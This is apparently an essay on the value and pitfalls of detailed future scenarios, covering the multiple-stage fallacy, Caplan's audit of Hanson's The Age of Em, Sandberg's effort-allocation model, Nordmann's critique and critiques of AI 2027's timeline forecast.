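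A commenter, Richard, objected that most detailed scenarios are meant to convey that something like them will happen, not that every detail will. If so, the improbability of the exact details counts against a claim the author never made. Yudkowsky's habit still applies to whatever the author does claim, but readers need to know how loosely to take the story before they add up bits.

### Splitting an outcome into stages

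In 2016, Yudkowsky warned about the opposite mistake, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy (he had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy"). Someone can make almost any outcome seem very unlikely by dividing it into stages, giving each stage a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities together.

His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style account, Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. With two left at 50 per cent each, his chance of winning would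 have been 25 per cent, but prediction markets put it at about 75 per cent.

Yudkowsky saw three errors that people commonly make with this method:

- They use the probability that a stage had at the outset, when they need its probability in a world where all the previous stages have happened. A candidate who has survived four hard stages is probably stronger than anyone thought. Even people who know this find it hard to change their minds enough in imagination.
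- They overlook other routes. Trump won enough delegates that no convention fight took place, so he never needed to pass the sixth stage.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. With enough stages, moderate numbers will drive any product towards zero, and a sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI, shows how strong the third effect can be. Suppose the right probability for some outcome is 0.9, and a critic divides it into 24 parts that must all be true. If the critic gives each part a probability of 0.95, which seems generous, the product is only 0.29. To reach 0.9, each part would need about 0.996, and few people would feel comfortable stating a probability that high 24 times.

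Silver later judged his error less harshly than Yudkowsky did. In a passage quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2 or 5 per cent had been too low but that 10 or 15 per cent would have been appropriate. Reaching 12.5 per cent over six stages takes an average of about 0.71 per stage instead of 0.5, so a modest error at each stage was enough to make the final answer eight times too small. Trump's victory alone does not show that Silver was wrong to start with a low number, since unlikely candidates sometimes win. The gap between 25 and 75 per cent after four stages is stronger evidence of a mistake, because it suggests that his probabilities for the later stages were not properly conditional on the earlier ones.

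Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way, and cited an estimate by Jeff Kaufman as an egregious example. Kaufman had listed the ways that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) could fail, and had multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he could see only one serious route to revival. He put the chance of the main alternative, reviving the frozen body directly, below 0.1 per cent. He also said he had not been looking for reasons to say no, since he had chosen a threshold in advance and would have signed up if the answer had come out above it. But he accepted that the first version of his estimate had a flaw of the third kind, because its many "other" categories together gave a 75 per cent chance of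 failure.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Kaufman's conditioning could still be inadequate. By Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3 per cent chance that someone would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, there was probably a reason, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds at most of the later stages. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to imagine such reasons and account for them in about thirty separate estimates.

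Kaufman also defended the method in general, saying that it works much better than guessing the total when businesses estimate how many visitors will become customers. They routinely do this by multiplying the share who pass each step. Another commenter relayed a recollection that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting study, used staged estimates all the time. These are good reasons to reject Yudkowsky's blanket ban, but weaker reasons to trust the method on the far future, because a business can measure the conditional probability of passing each step, while Silver had to imagine his probabilities.

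The chain rule is correct, and a reply to the dialogue says that believing it false would be the real "fallacy fallacy". Whether to multiply the stages depends on whether they are all necessary. For the question "Will all of *AI 2027* happen as written?", every claim in it is necessary by definition, so a tiny product is the right answer, though burdensome details can mislead readers into expecting a higher one. For the question "Will AI surpass humans at research by the end of the decade?", most of those claims are optional, so multiplying them would commit the multiple-stage fallacy and give far too low a number.

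Even with the right stages, the final probability can change a great deal depending on how the stages affect one another. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model in which humanity survives advanced AI if any one of four safeguards works: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying people, or people can detect and disable any system that would. If each has an even chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the probability of disaster is 6.25 per cent. But some of the best methods for overseeing AI may rely on well-behaved AI, and those would be useless once the third safeguard had failed. If half of the methods are like that, oversight fails three times in four, and the probability of disaster rises to 9.4 per cent. If another group of methods depends on a ban, it rises to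 10.4 per cent.

Grossi then allows for safeguards that nobody has thought of. Adding one with an even chance of failing halves the original figure to 3.1 per cent, and adding four reduces it to 0.39 per cent. He concludes that no number or range for the unknown safeguards has a sensible basis. Grossi uses even chances to represent ignorance and acknowledges that the principle behind them is controversial, so his figures are not estimates of the danger. They show that a person who starts with the same attitude to every stage can arrive at 0.39 or 10.4 per cent, depending on which stages and connections they think of.

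He also doubts that the stages can be put in a fixed order. An attempt to ban AI research might fail, but funding could dry up in the meantime and leave people with outdated methods of oversight. A scenario that moves straight from the failed ban to the next event could miss how the failure changes the odds of later events.

### A test on five pages

In June 2016, Hanson and Caplan tried to find out how much of *The Age of Em* depends on a single claim. Caplan had noticed that many of the book's arguments are analogies: ems are copies of people, so they will behave as people usually do in the same situation. But only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans would be copied. If employers chose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", the analogies would fail together. Caplan (2016) first estimated a 90 per cent error rate on this basis.

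Caplan was saying that the book's other claims depend on the choice of people to copy. Hanson disagreed. He listed claims that he thought would survive almost any change in em personality, including low wages, the effect of traffic congestion on city size, delays in virtual meetings between fast minds, and the practice of training a few copies and then using many. He also thought that moderate changes in character would leave most analogies usable. He pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that people today can still understand them.

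Hanson and Caplan also had to agree on what counts as an error. Hanson wanted critics to take his premises as given, however improbable they were, and ask whether each forecast fitted simple, widely accepted academic theory. He then asked how he would rank among tenured social scientists set the same task. Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

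In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan used a random number generator to choose the five pages for the test Hanson had proposed. He drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, which make up three of the book's six parts. He quoted 23 passages and commented on each. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson turned the comments into a score by setting four passages aside and counting the rest as accepted or rejected.

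| Page | Main subject | Accepted | Rejected | Put aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Growth and innovation | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 216 | Cities | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 241 | Clans and types of work | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 304 | Identity and loyalty | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 336 | Ordinary humans | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | 12 | 4 |

On page 189, Caplan doubted that em innovation would come mostly from many small improvements, because the innovators would be so alike. On page 216, he asked why computer viruses would not trouble ems as germs trouble humans, and why virtual beings would need to live near each other. Nearly all his rejections on pages 241 and 304 were about personality. He expected that ems would not disagree among themselves or fake illness to avoid work. On page 336, he agreed that humans without assets or support would probably starve, but he rejected the forecast that the human share of wealth would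 gradually shrink, because he expected ems to own nothing.

Caplan's revised figure of 80 per cent was loose, since he did not know how to score the exercise. Hanson counted 12 failures out of 19, or 63 per cent. The difference may lie in three passages that Caplan marked "Very vague, but ok", which Hanson counted as successes. Counting them as failures gives 15 out of 19, or 79 per cent, though Caplan did not explain his figure. One of the passages that Hanson put aside is also debatable. He thought Caplan had misread him on whether nations would merge, but the page does say that "nations and cities would merge".

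Hanson attributed six of the twelve rejections to Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots, and said that without that belief Caplan would have found him only 31 per cent wrong. That figure, 6 out of 19, assumes that Caplan would otherwise have accepted all six passages. Excluding them as undecided gives 6 out of 13, or 46 per cent.

Hanson's division also understates how much the book depends on Caplan's premise. Caplan expected humans to treat ems as slaves, and by Hanson's own account that explains two more rejections, one on page 189 and the one about wealth on page 336. In total, eight of the nineteen scored passages (42 per cent) fail because of Caplan's view about who would be copied and how humans would treat ems. This is a lot for one premise, but it is less than half of what Caplan first estimated. Some passages, including the hope that ems would leave human retirees alone,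 did better on his view.

The other four rejections concern cities, innovation and security. Hanson listed city size among the claims that did not depend on personality. Caplan rejected it for a reason unrelated to personality, which supports Hanson on that point, but being independent of one doubtful premise did not make the claim convincing. Hanson replied that virtual meetings between fast ems work well only over short distances, because signals crossing a city would cause noticeable delays, and that perhaps a fifth of ems do physical work.

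With only nineteen passages, a result of 63 per cent would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, even if the passages were independent draws. The uncertainty is wider than that because four of the six rejections based on robot-like ems come from a single page. The sample also left out the book's treatment of physics and computing, which probably depends less on personality, so the share for the whole book is likely to be lower. The only judges were the critic who proposed the premise and the author who disputed it.

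The test could not settle whether the premise is true. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that none of the dozens of articles on productivity he had used suggested that robot-like workers did best in modern jobs. By Hanson's account in *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan then argued that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and that self-interested humans would decide which brains to copy. Hanson answered that the first scans would destroy the brains they copied, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will.

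## The use of a scenario that will not come true as written

Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that the chance of his exact scenario happening is much less than one in a thousand (quoted in Sandberg, *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*). But he expects the book to be a useful guide to many similar futures. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without assuming that they hold.

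Hanson concedes little with the first number, since the joint probability of hundreds of claims is always tiny. The case for the book depends on the other two, which readers can use to infer how likely he thinks his assumptions are. If the book were useful only in futures that meet those assumptions, their probability would have to be about one in three, because a third of 30 per cent is 10 per cent. If their probability were only 15 per cent, such futures would supply 4.5 of the 10 percentage points. To supply the rest, the book would have to be useful in about 6 per cent of futures where the assumptions fail.

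Hanson later gave a lower figure and a stricter definition. In the preface to the 2018 paperback, which he posted on his blog Overcoming Bias as *Age of Em Paperback*, he claimed at least a 5 per cent chance of usefully informing the real future. That requires something like brain emulation to be the first kind of human-level machine intelligence, and his analysis to be mostly right about what follows.

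### What "usefully informed" could mean

"Mostly right" is a demanding standard. Caplan accepted seven of the 19 passages he scored in his five-page test, so by his marking the book would fall short even in a world full of ems. His main complaint was about the reasoning rather than the technology. He wrote at Econlib that he could have suspended his disbelief about emulation if Hanson had reasoned rigorously from it. His criticism therefore applies directly to the 30 per cent figure, which takes the premises as given.

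A looser standard is whether people who read the book made better predictions or decisions than they would have without it. By this standard, a mostly wrong book could still be useful. Caplan accepted that an em economy would grow faster, and a finance ministry might care more about that than about everything Hanson wrote on clans. But a scenario can also mislead, and a fair assessment would count the effort it misdirected. For example, a government that prepared laws for clans to share legal liability would have wasted its time if ems turned out to be property.

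Neither standard is easy to check. There will be only one future, so nobody can count the share of futures that the book informs. If ems arrive and the book is useless, that will be weak evidence against Hanson, because a 30 per cent estimate allows for failure seven times in ten. If ems never arrive, the estimate will go untested. The looser standard also requires a comparison with people who had not read the book. If ems did arrive, someone could run a small version by giving one group of forecasters the premises and another the premises and the book, then scoring both groups' predictions. The book's numbers are Hanson's judgement of his own work, and he did not derive them from a track record.

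### Which claims carry over

Ordinary AI has advanced a great deal since 2016, and emulation of a human brain remains a distant prospect. So if *The Age of Em* proves useful, it may well be in a world where its main premise turned out to be false. How much of the book still applies in that world depends on which assumptions each of its claims depends on. The claims below come from Hanson's chapter summaries.

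| Claim about ems | What it needs | With AI that nobody copied from a brain |
|---|---|---|
| The economy grows much faster | Factories that make workers as fast as other capital | Still follows |
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | Copyable workers and competing suppliers | Still follows for work the AI can do |
| Firms train one worker, then make many copies | Skills that survive copying | Still follows |
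| Minds at 1,000 times human speed meet only within 15 km | The speed of light, and a need for conversation | Follows if the AIs converse |
| Workers retire within a few subjective centuries | Minds that grow inflexible with experience, as brains do | Doubtful |
| Workers tend to be married and religious | Human personalities, and selection among them | No reason to expect it |

Sandberg thinks the growth result is fairly robust, because an economy should grow radically if capital can be turned almost directly into labour, whether that labour comes from ems or from other AI. Hanson's claim about copying trained workers already describes AI companies, which train a model once and run it many times. But software has always worked that way, so he deserves little credit for the claim.

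The 15 kilometres follow from the speed of light. A signal at that speed can travel 15 kilometres and back in a ten-thousandth of a second. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human one would experience that as a tenth of a second, about the longest delay that doesn't disrupt a conversation. Any mind that worked at that speed would face the same limit. But AIs that could copy their knowledge to one another might have little need for meetings, which would weaken Hanson's conclusions about cities even though the physics was right.

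The claims in the last two rows depend on ems being human. So does a rule Hanson described in his Los Angeles Review of Books interview. When he doesn't know why people do something, he assumes that ems will go on doing it, so he expects ems to swear because people do. The rule is reasonable for copies of people but gives no guidance about a mind that was never a person. The general economics is therefore likely to be the most useful part of the book, and it also needs the least detail about ems.

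### The argument from neglect

Hanson also defends the book by arguing that hardly anyone else was studying its subject, while ordinary AI got about a hundred times as much attention without being a hundred times as likely to come first. In *Idea Talkers Clump*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he offered to pay $100 if other AI came first, in return for $1,000 if ems did. He presumably thought ems had a better than one in eleven chance of coming first, which is where the bet breaks even.

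His second premise was that returns diminish, so early work on a scenario is the most productive. He saw little sign that this subject needed some minimum number of researchers before it could make progress, and while writing the book he had noticed sharply diminishing returns to his own effort. He concluded that attention should be spread more evenly across scenarios than probability is, so that a scenario 1 per cent as likely as its rival would deserve much more than 1 per cent of the thinkers.

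He soon withdrew that conclusion. He added a note to the post saying Owen Cotton-Barratt had reminded him of the standard result that if value grows with the logarithm of effort, it is best to divide effort in proportion to probability, not more evenly.

Hanson also gave a proportional rule of thumb to the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. If the future deserves a hundred books about scenarios, he said, each scenario with at least a 1 per cent chance deserves one of them. The 2018 preface uses twenty books and a 5 per cent scenario. The rule works only for broad scenarios. Hanson's exact picture has a chance of less than one in a thousand and would deserve less than a tenth of a book, so he has to mean the whole range of futures around it. He has some freedom in deciding how wide that range is.

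### Sandberg's model

Sandberg shared Hanson's intuition and built a small model to test it. In the model, exactly one of *N* possible scenarios will happen, and scenario *i* has probability P_i. People divide one unit of effort among the scenarios, and a_i is the share they give to scenario *i*. The payoff is the square root of the effort they spent on the scenario that happens. Returns therefore diminish, since quadrupling the effort only doubles the payoff.

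The expected payoff is the sum of P_i × √a_i over all the scenarios. At the best split, moving a little effort from one scenario to another gains nothing, which means that the value of a little more effort is the same everywhere. For scenario *i* that value is

P_i / (2√a_i).

If this is equal for every scenario, √a_i must be proportional to P_i, so effort (a_i) should be proportional to the square of probability (P_i²). If two scenarios have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, so the likelier one should get 16 times as much effort.

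This is the opposite of what Hanson first argued. Diminishing returns justify spending something on the less likely scenario, but with square-root returns the best share to spend on it is smaller than its probability. But a moderately wrong split lowers the expected payoff only a little. In this example, the expected payoff is 0.825 for the 16 to 1 split, 0.805 for a 4 to 1 split, and 0.8 for putting everything on the likelier scenario. An even split does much worse, at 0.707.

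Sandberg reached a similar result by simulation. He drew the scenarios' probabilities at random many times and tried splitting effort based on different powers of those probabilities. With two scenarios, an even split had an average payoff of 0.71, and the best splits averaged about 0.8. Favouring the more likely scenario did better than an even split about three-quarters of the time. With a hundred scenarios, every payoff was smaller because the effort was spread thinner and people were less likely to back the right scenario.

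The answer changes with how fast returns diminish:

| What happens when effort doubles | Effort should follow | Split for 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff rises by 41 per cent (square root) | Probability squared | 16 to 1 |
| The payoff rises by a fixed amount (logarithm) | Probability | 4 to 1 |
| The remaining ignorance halves | Square root of probability | 2 to 1 |

Only returns that diminish faster than the logarithm, as in the last row, support spreading effort more evenly than probability.

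Hanson's complaint that ems are neglected depends heavily on how quickly the returns to attention diminish, which nobody has measured. If his factor of ten gives the true odds and returns are logarithmic, ordinary AI should get ten times as much attention as ems. It was getting about a hundred times as much, so an extra hour on ems would have been worth ten times an extra hour on AI. With square-root returns, the same odds justify a split of 100 to 1, which is the neglect he was complaining about. His complaint would still have some force in that case if he thought ems were likelier than one in eleven.

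### When the probabilities are guesses

The model so far assumes that people know the probabilities. Sandberg next assumed that they know nothing, and replaced the probabilities they use with random numbers. Splitting effort evenly across scenarios then became the best policy. Concentrating effort lowered the average payoff surprisingly little, because occasionally someone had backed the scenario that came true and gained a lot. Sandberg compares this to a forecaster who wins intense praise for once analysing the right scenario in great detail but is wrong about everything else.

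For cases in between, he mixed true probabilities with noise. When the estimates were half truth and half noise, the best rule was again to square them. With less truth, the best power fell roughly in proportion, to about one when a quarter of the estimate was true. So even with square-root returns, people with poor estimates should spend in rough proportion to them. A simpler explanation is that people who distrust their estimates should first move them towards equal probabilities and then square them. For someone who knows nothing, the probabilities become equal and remain so after squaring.

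People could also spend some effort finding out which scenarios are likely before studying any of them. Sandberg found this surprisingly inefficient, because it leaves less effort for the study itself, and dividing that effort better among the scenarios gains only a little. It was worthwhile only when the information was easy to get.

In the end he sided with Hanson. The number of possible futures is very large, forecasting has strongly diminishing returns, and so does narrowing the probabilities, as climate modellers have found. He concluded that people should concentrate less on their favourite scenarios and explore as many as feasible. This is a judgement about which version of the model resembles futures studies, and the mathematics alone does not settle it.

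It is also a better argument for many scenarios than for one very detailed one. Sandberg notes that each scenario takes a minimum amount of work, which forces people to concentrate their effort, and *The Age of Em* took years. If the early work on a neglected subject is the most productive, the first fifty pages on ems were much more valuable than the last fifty. Despite diminishing returns, Hanson added 18 per cent more words and over 42 per cent more citations for the paperback, which by his own account made it only a bit easier to read.

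The model leaves out the benefit that work on one scenario can have for similar futures, and Hanson's 10 per cent seems partly to depend on that benefit. Adding it does not necessarily help him. If effort on either of the two scenarios is worth a quarter as much when the other one happens, it is best to put everything into the scenario with a probability of 0.8, because that work already gives some protection if the other occurs. If studying ems teaches people about AI, the reverse is presumably also true, which would mean that ems were less neglected than they looked. Hanson needs the benefit to run mostly from ems to AI. He has a reason to think it might, since known facts about brains and people make ems easier to analyse than other AI. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that, like other theorists, he was looking for his keys under the lamppost.

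By 2019, Robin Hanson had concluded that the effort spent on a scenario should roughly follow its probability, "with some kicker for extremity of consequences". He said this in an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought the adjustment should be modest because nobody knows how extreme a scenario's consequences are before exploring it. He also thought that people who think seriously about the future gave far too much of their attention to AI risk.

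### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann would reject much of this accounting, because he thinks people who work out the consequences of a possible development often come to treat it as something that will happen. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised debates about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement for this pattern, in which a sentence begins with a development that is merely possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. In his words, "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

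One of Nordmann's examples came from a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the workshop's draft minutes, such communication might be as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that spelling by concentration was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. Another example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, because ruling it out was a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann complained that this treated uncertainty as a sufficient reason to take something seriously.

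Paralysed patients were not communicating at the speed of speech by 2020, but the advice to consider human-level AI by 2050 was good. Anyone who dismissed the subject as incredible in 2007 lost years of preparation. This shows that seeming incredible is a poor reason to dismiss a scenario. It does not make Bostrom's inference valid, since the same reasoning would justify worrying about almost anything.

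Nordmann's second complaint was that "ethical concern is a scarce resource". He argued that debates about thought-controlled machines drew attention away from deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' movements and moods. He contrasted these debates with the one over global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

A defender of remote scenarios can accept that attention is scarce and still disagree about how much of it those scenarios should get. In Sandberg's model, a scenario with a 1 per cent chance, set against a single alternative, should get about one ten-thousandth of the effort if returns grow with the square root of effort, and one hundredth if they grow logarithmically. The first share is small enough to satisfy most critics. But if the unlikely scenario matters a hundred times as much, its higher stakes offset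 its low probability, and it should get about half the effort under either rule. Nordmann's worry then applies to the stakes as well, because people can imagine stakes as easily as they can imagine technologies, and a large enough guess about them will justify attention to any "if".

Hanson shares some of this impatience. He asked AI Impacts to picture people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction, and thought most early work on AI risk was similarly premature. He still wanted a few people, perhaps a dozen, to keep checking whether it was time to start. His comparison relied on his view that human-level AI was at least a century away, and AI progress since 2019 has made that view very hard to defend.

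Nordmann thought visions of enhanced humans could help people learn about their present values, as philosophers' improbable cases do, provided nobody mistook them for foresight. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation on similar grounds, arguing that it can bring out neglected values, reframe issues and raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. A short thought experiment can do all of this, so these benefits do little to justify working out a whole economy. Nordmann also accepted scrutiny of visions that support research already under way. *AI 2027* meets that condition more easily than *The Age of Em* because companies are spending heavily to build the kind of AI it describes.

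Armin Grunwald, writing about the same dispute, accepts speculation about future technology if the people speculating make clear what kind of knowledge they are offering. Hanson largely meets that condition, since he states his assumptions and puts numbers on them. Sandberg nevertheless thought Hanson had done too little to show that emulation was plausible, which made the book look a bit too much like the speculation Nordmann attacked. Hanson also makes the slide in a small way in his chapter summaries, which present brain emulation as the probable origin of the next era, even though he had offered to bet on ems at odds that needed only a one-in-eleven chance to break even, and in his 2018 preface he called the book an analysis of "a 5% scenario".

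## How specific claims invite correction

The main defence of detail is that a scenario almost certain to be wrong can still be useful if people can find out where it is wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that making concrete predictions, and encouraging others to state their disagreements publicly, makes it possible to work out years later who was right.

### Content and probability

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that a statement's content rises as its probability falls. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" gives more information than "it will rain on Friday", and it is less likely to be true. Popper identified content with what a statement rules out, so one simple measure of it is 1 minus the statement's probability. "It will rain or it won't" rules out nothing, so it has a probability of 1 and a content of 0. Anyone who wants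 only high probability should therefore say very little. Popper concluded that scientists cannot be aiming at high probability, because they want theories with a lot of content.

Suppose someone thinks that, if ems arrive, the probability is 0.8 that "most wages fall below today's level" and 0.5 that "most wages fall below today's level and end up within a factor of four of the cost of hardware". By Popper's measure (one minus the probability), the claims have contents of 0.2 and 0.5. If hardware then costs $2 an hour and most ems earn $15, the first claim may well be true, but the second is false. That error would give economists a reason to ask what was holding wages up, which the vaguer claim would not.

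Detail makes a claim easier to refute when it is added to the prediction, but harder to refute when it is added to the condition. A long list of stated assumptions can therefore make a scenario look bold while making it harder to refute. For example, "If ems come first, wages fall to subsistence" is false whenever ems come first and wages stay high. If the condition also requires that governments leave markets alone, the claim is false in only some of those cases. Hanson takes lightly regulated markets as given, so high em wages in a heavily regulated economy would not count against his prediction.

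Popper is awkward to cite in support of technology forecasting, because he argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. His reason was that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. He did accept conditional predictions about society, and *The Age of Em* fits that description better than *AI 2027* does. But people can sometimes foresee that a discovery is coming without knowing what it will be. Popper's point about content also does not depend on his view of history.

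### Which claim to blame

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. They need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, so when the prediction fails, they learn only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false. When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory, they blamed the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet, which they named Vulcan, but this time the error was in Newton's theory.

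A scenario also combines several assumptions, and publishing them with their probabilities helps readers find the error when a prediction fails. Suppose a prediction comes true if and only if three independent assumptions all hold, and someone gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6. If the prediction fails, the chances that each assumption is false become about 9, 37 and 74 per cent. (They add up to more than 100 because several can fail together.) Readers should therefore check the third assumption first, which they couldn't have known from the prediction alone.

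Detail helps readers correct a scenario only if it includes the assumptions. Much of the detail in *AI 2027* describes events, and if one does not happen, readers still have to guess which assumption led to the prediction. The critics who moved its dates the most worked on the code behind the forecast, where the assumptions are explicit.

### A taste for narrow estimates

Correction also depends on readers caring about errors. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster tested something close to this in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). They showed people a question, the correct answer and two estimated ranges, and asked which estimate was better. When the question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations, about 90 per cent of people preferred "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", although the answer was 159 and only the wider range contained it. Most people also preferred "$18 to $20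 billion" to "$20 to $40 billion" as an estimate of American federal spending on education, although the true figure was $22.5 billion.

Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, an estimate's badness is

|t − m| / g + α ln g,

where t is the true value, m is the middle of the range, g is its width, and α is the weight a person puts on informativeness. The narrow range for the United Nations misses by 14 with a width of 10, so its first term is 1.4. The wide one has a first term of only 0.06, but it pays heavily for its width of 250. Anyone whose α is above about 0.4 will prefer the narrow range.

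This gives some support to presenting detail. Readers seem to accept some error in exchange for an informative answer, and their preference was not foolish, since the middle of the narrow range was closer to the truth in both questions. But these people knew the right answer and still chose the estimate that excluded it. If readers so easily forgive a narrow range that misses the truth, an author loses little by being wrong and has a reason to give narrower ranges than the evidence allows.

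### Readers of the drafts

Hanson sought corrections before he published. In *Wanted*, a call for critics on his blog, he described a plan to write a plain "pre-book" for experts, collect their objections, and only then write something for a wide audience. His draft had 62,000 words then and 212,000 when Oxford University Press accepted the book, so people who commented on the first version saw a draft less than a third as long.

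More than 150 people commented on drafts. Hanson summarised their most common criticisms in the book's *Finale*, and they are surprisingly general. He thought the most frequent, counting people who declined to read the draft, was probably "who cares?" Others, he remarks, did not so much have specific complaints as doubt that anyone could estimate the social consequences of a technology decades ahead. A one-page summary would have drawn the same two responses. But the list is biased towards general criticisms, because when a reader points out a specific mistake in a draft, the author can fix it and no longer needs to list it.

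Several published reviews also passed over the details. According to *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson's survey of them, Zoe Williams in the Guardian used the book to ask how a world without work should distribute resources. Ronald Bailey at Reason summarised it at length but offered little judgement beyond noting that other futurists had described other paths. The economist Tyler Cowen liked it but cared more about its indirect uses, such as commentary on the present world. Caplan was unusual in going through 23 passages and accepting or rejecting nearly all of them.

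Kokotajlo's corrections are easier to follow because he left his original sentences in place. The 2024 entry in *What 2026 looks like* has most Americans getting their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Katja Grace, a researcher, pointed out that this was probably an exaggeration, since many people over forty relied on television, radio and print, and many others went straight to news websites. Kokotajlo added her point in brackets. He still expected social media to become more important by 2024, but no longer knew whether its share would pass half. The day after posting, he made another addition after learning that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users and a market of $420 million a year. Both corrections relied on facts that people could look up in 2021, and readers can check an author's description of the present far more easily than the predictions built on it.

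### Prizes and bets

*AI 2027* came with cash rewards for criticism and alternative scenarios. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, if the change would have made them write a substantially different scenario. It also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

Within weeks, a writer called Yitzi published the first rival scenario, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together pushed the decisive AI advances into the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen and that such shocks were one reason their median dates were later than their modal date. As with Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection, each shock was unlikely enough to leave out, although at least one would probably happen. Yitzi's story made the gap between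 the median and modal dates much easier to see, though it did not expose a mistake.

Some critics objected to single claims. The YouTube channel AI Explained doubted that the public would stay calm about AI systems that could hack on their own. In the scenario, only 4 per cent of Americans tell Gallup in 2027 that AI is the country's most important problem. The authors defended the number by pointing out that climate change had just scored 1 per cent in the same poll. Neither side persuaded the other, but they were arguing about a number that Gallup would measure.

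The team also invited bets. Diego Basch bet $100 against the team's $100 that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the team's $100 that by April 2028 the new scenario would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. The team needs only a one-in-nine chance of winning that bet to break even, yet the post announcing it included a complaint that they were practically giving Kulveit money.

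Most of the other offers depended on whether AI would start rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028. The team didn't want to make the same bet repeatedly, so they asked for conditional bets of the form "if there is an intelligence explosion in those years, X will happen". If the condition fails, the bet is void and the claim goes untested. In the earlier example, ems have a 0.2 chance of coming first, and if they do, subsistence wages have a 0.8 chance of following. The conditional claim therefore has a 0.16 chance of proving true, a 0.04 chance (0.2 × 0.2) of proving false, and a 0.8 chance of never being tested. Until the condition occurs, critics can only attack the reasoning, as Caplan did.

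### The errors in the timeline model

The most thorough correction of *AI 2027* came from titotal (2025), a blogger and computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examines one supporting document, the forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

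The forecast had two versions. The simpler one was based on time horizon, a measure used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, here 80 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a person. The forecast started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland thought this would require a horizon of ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

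They gave roughly 40 per cent of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

So the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although its median was 2035.

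The team answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since on their theory doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help much with titotal's other complaint, that the data could not single out this curve. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched METR's results well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

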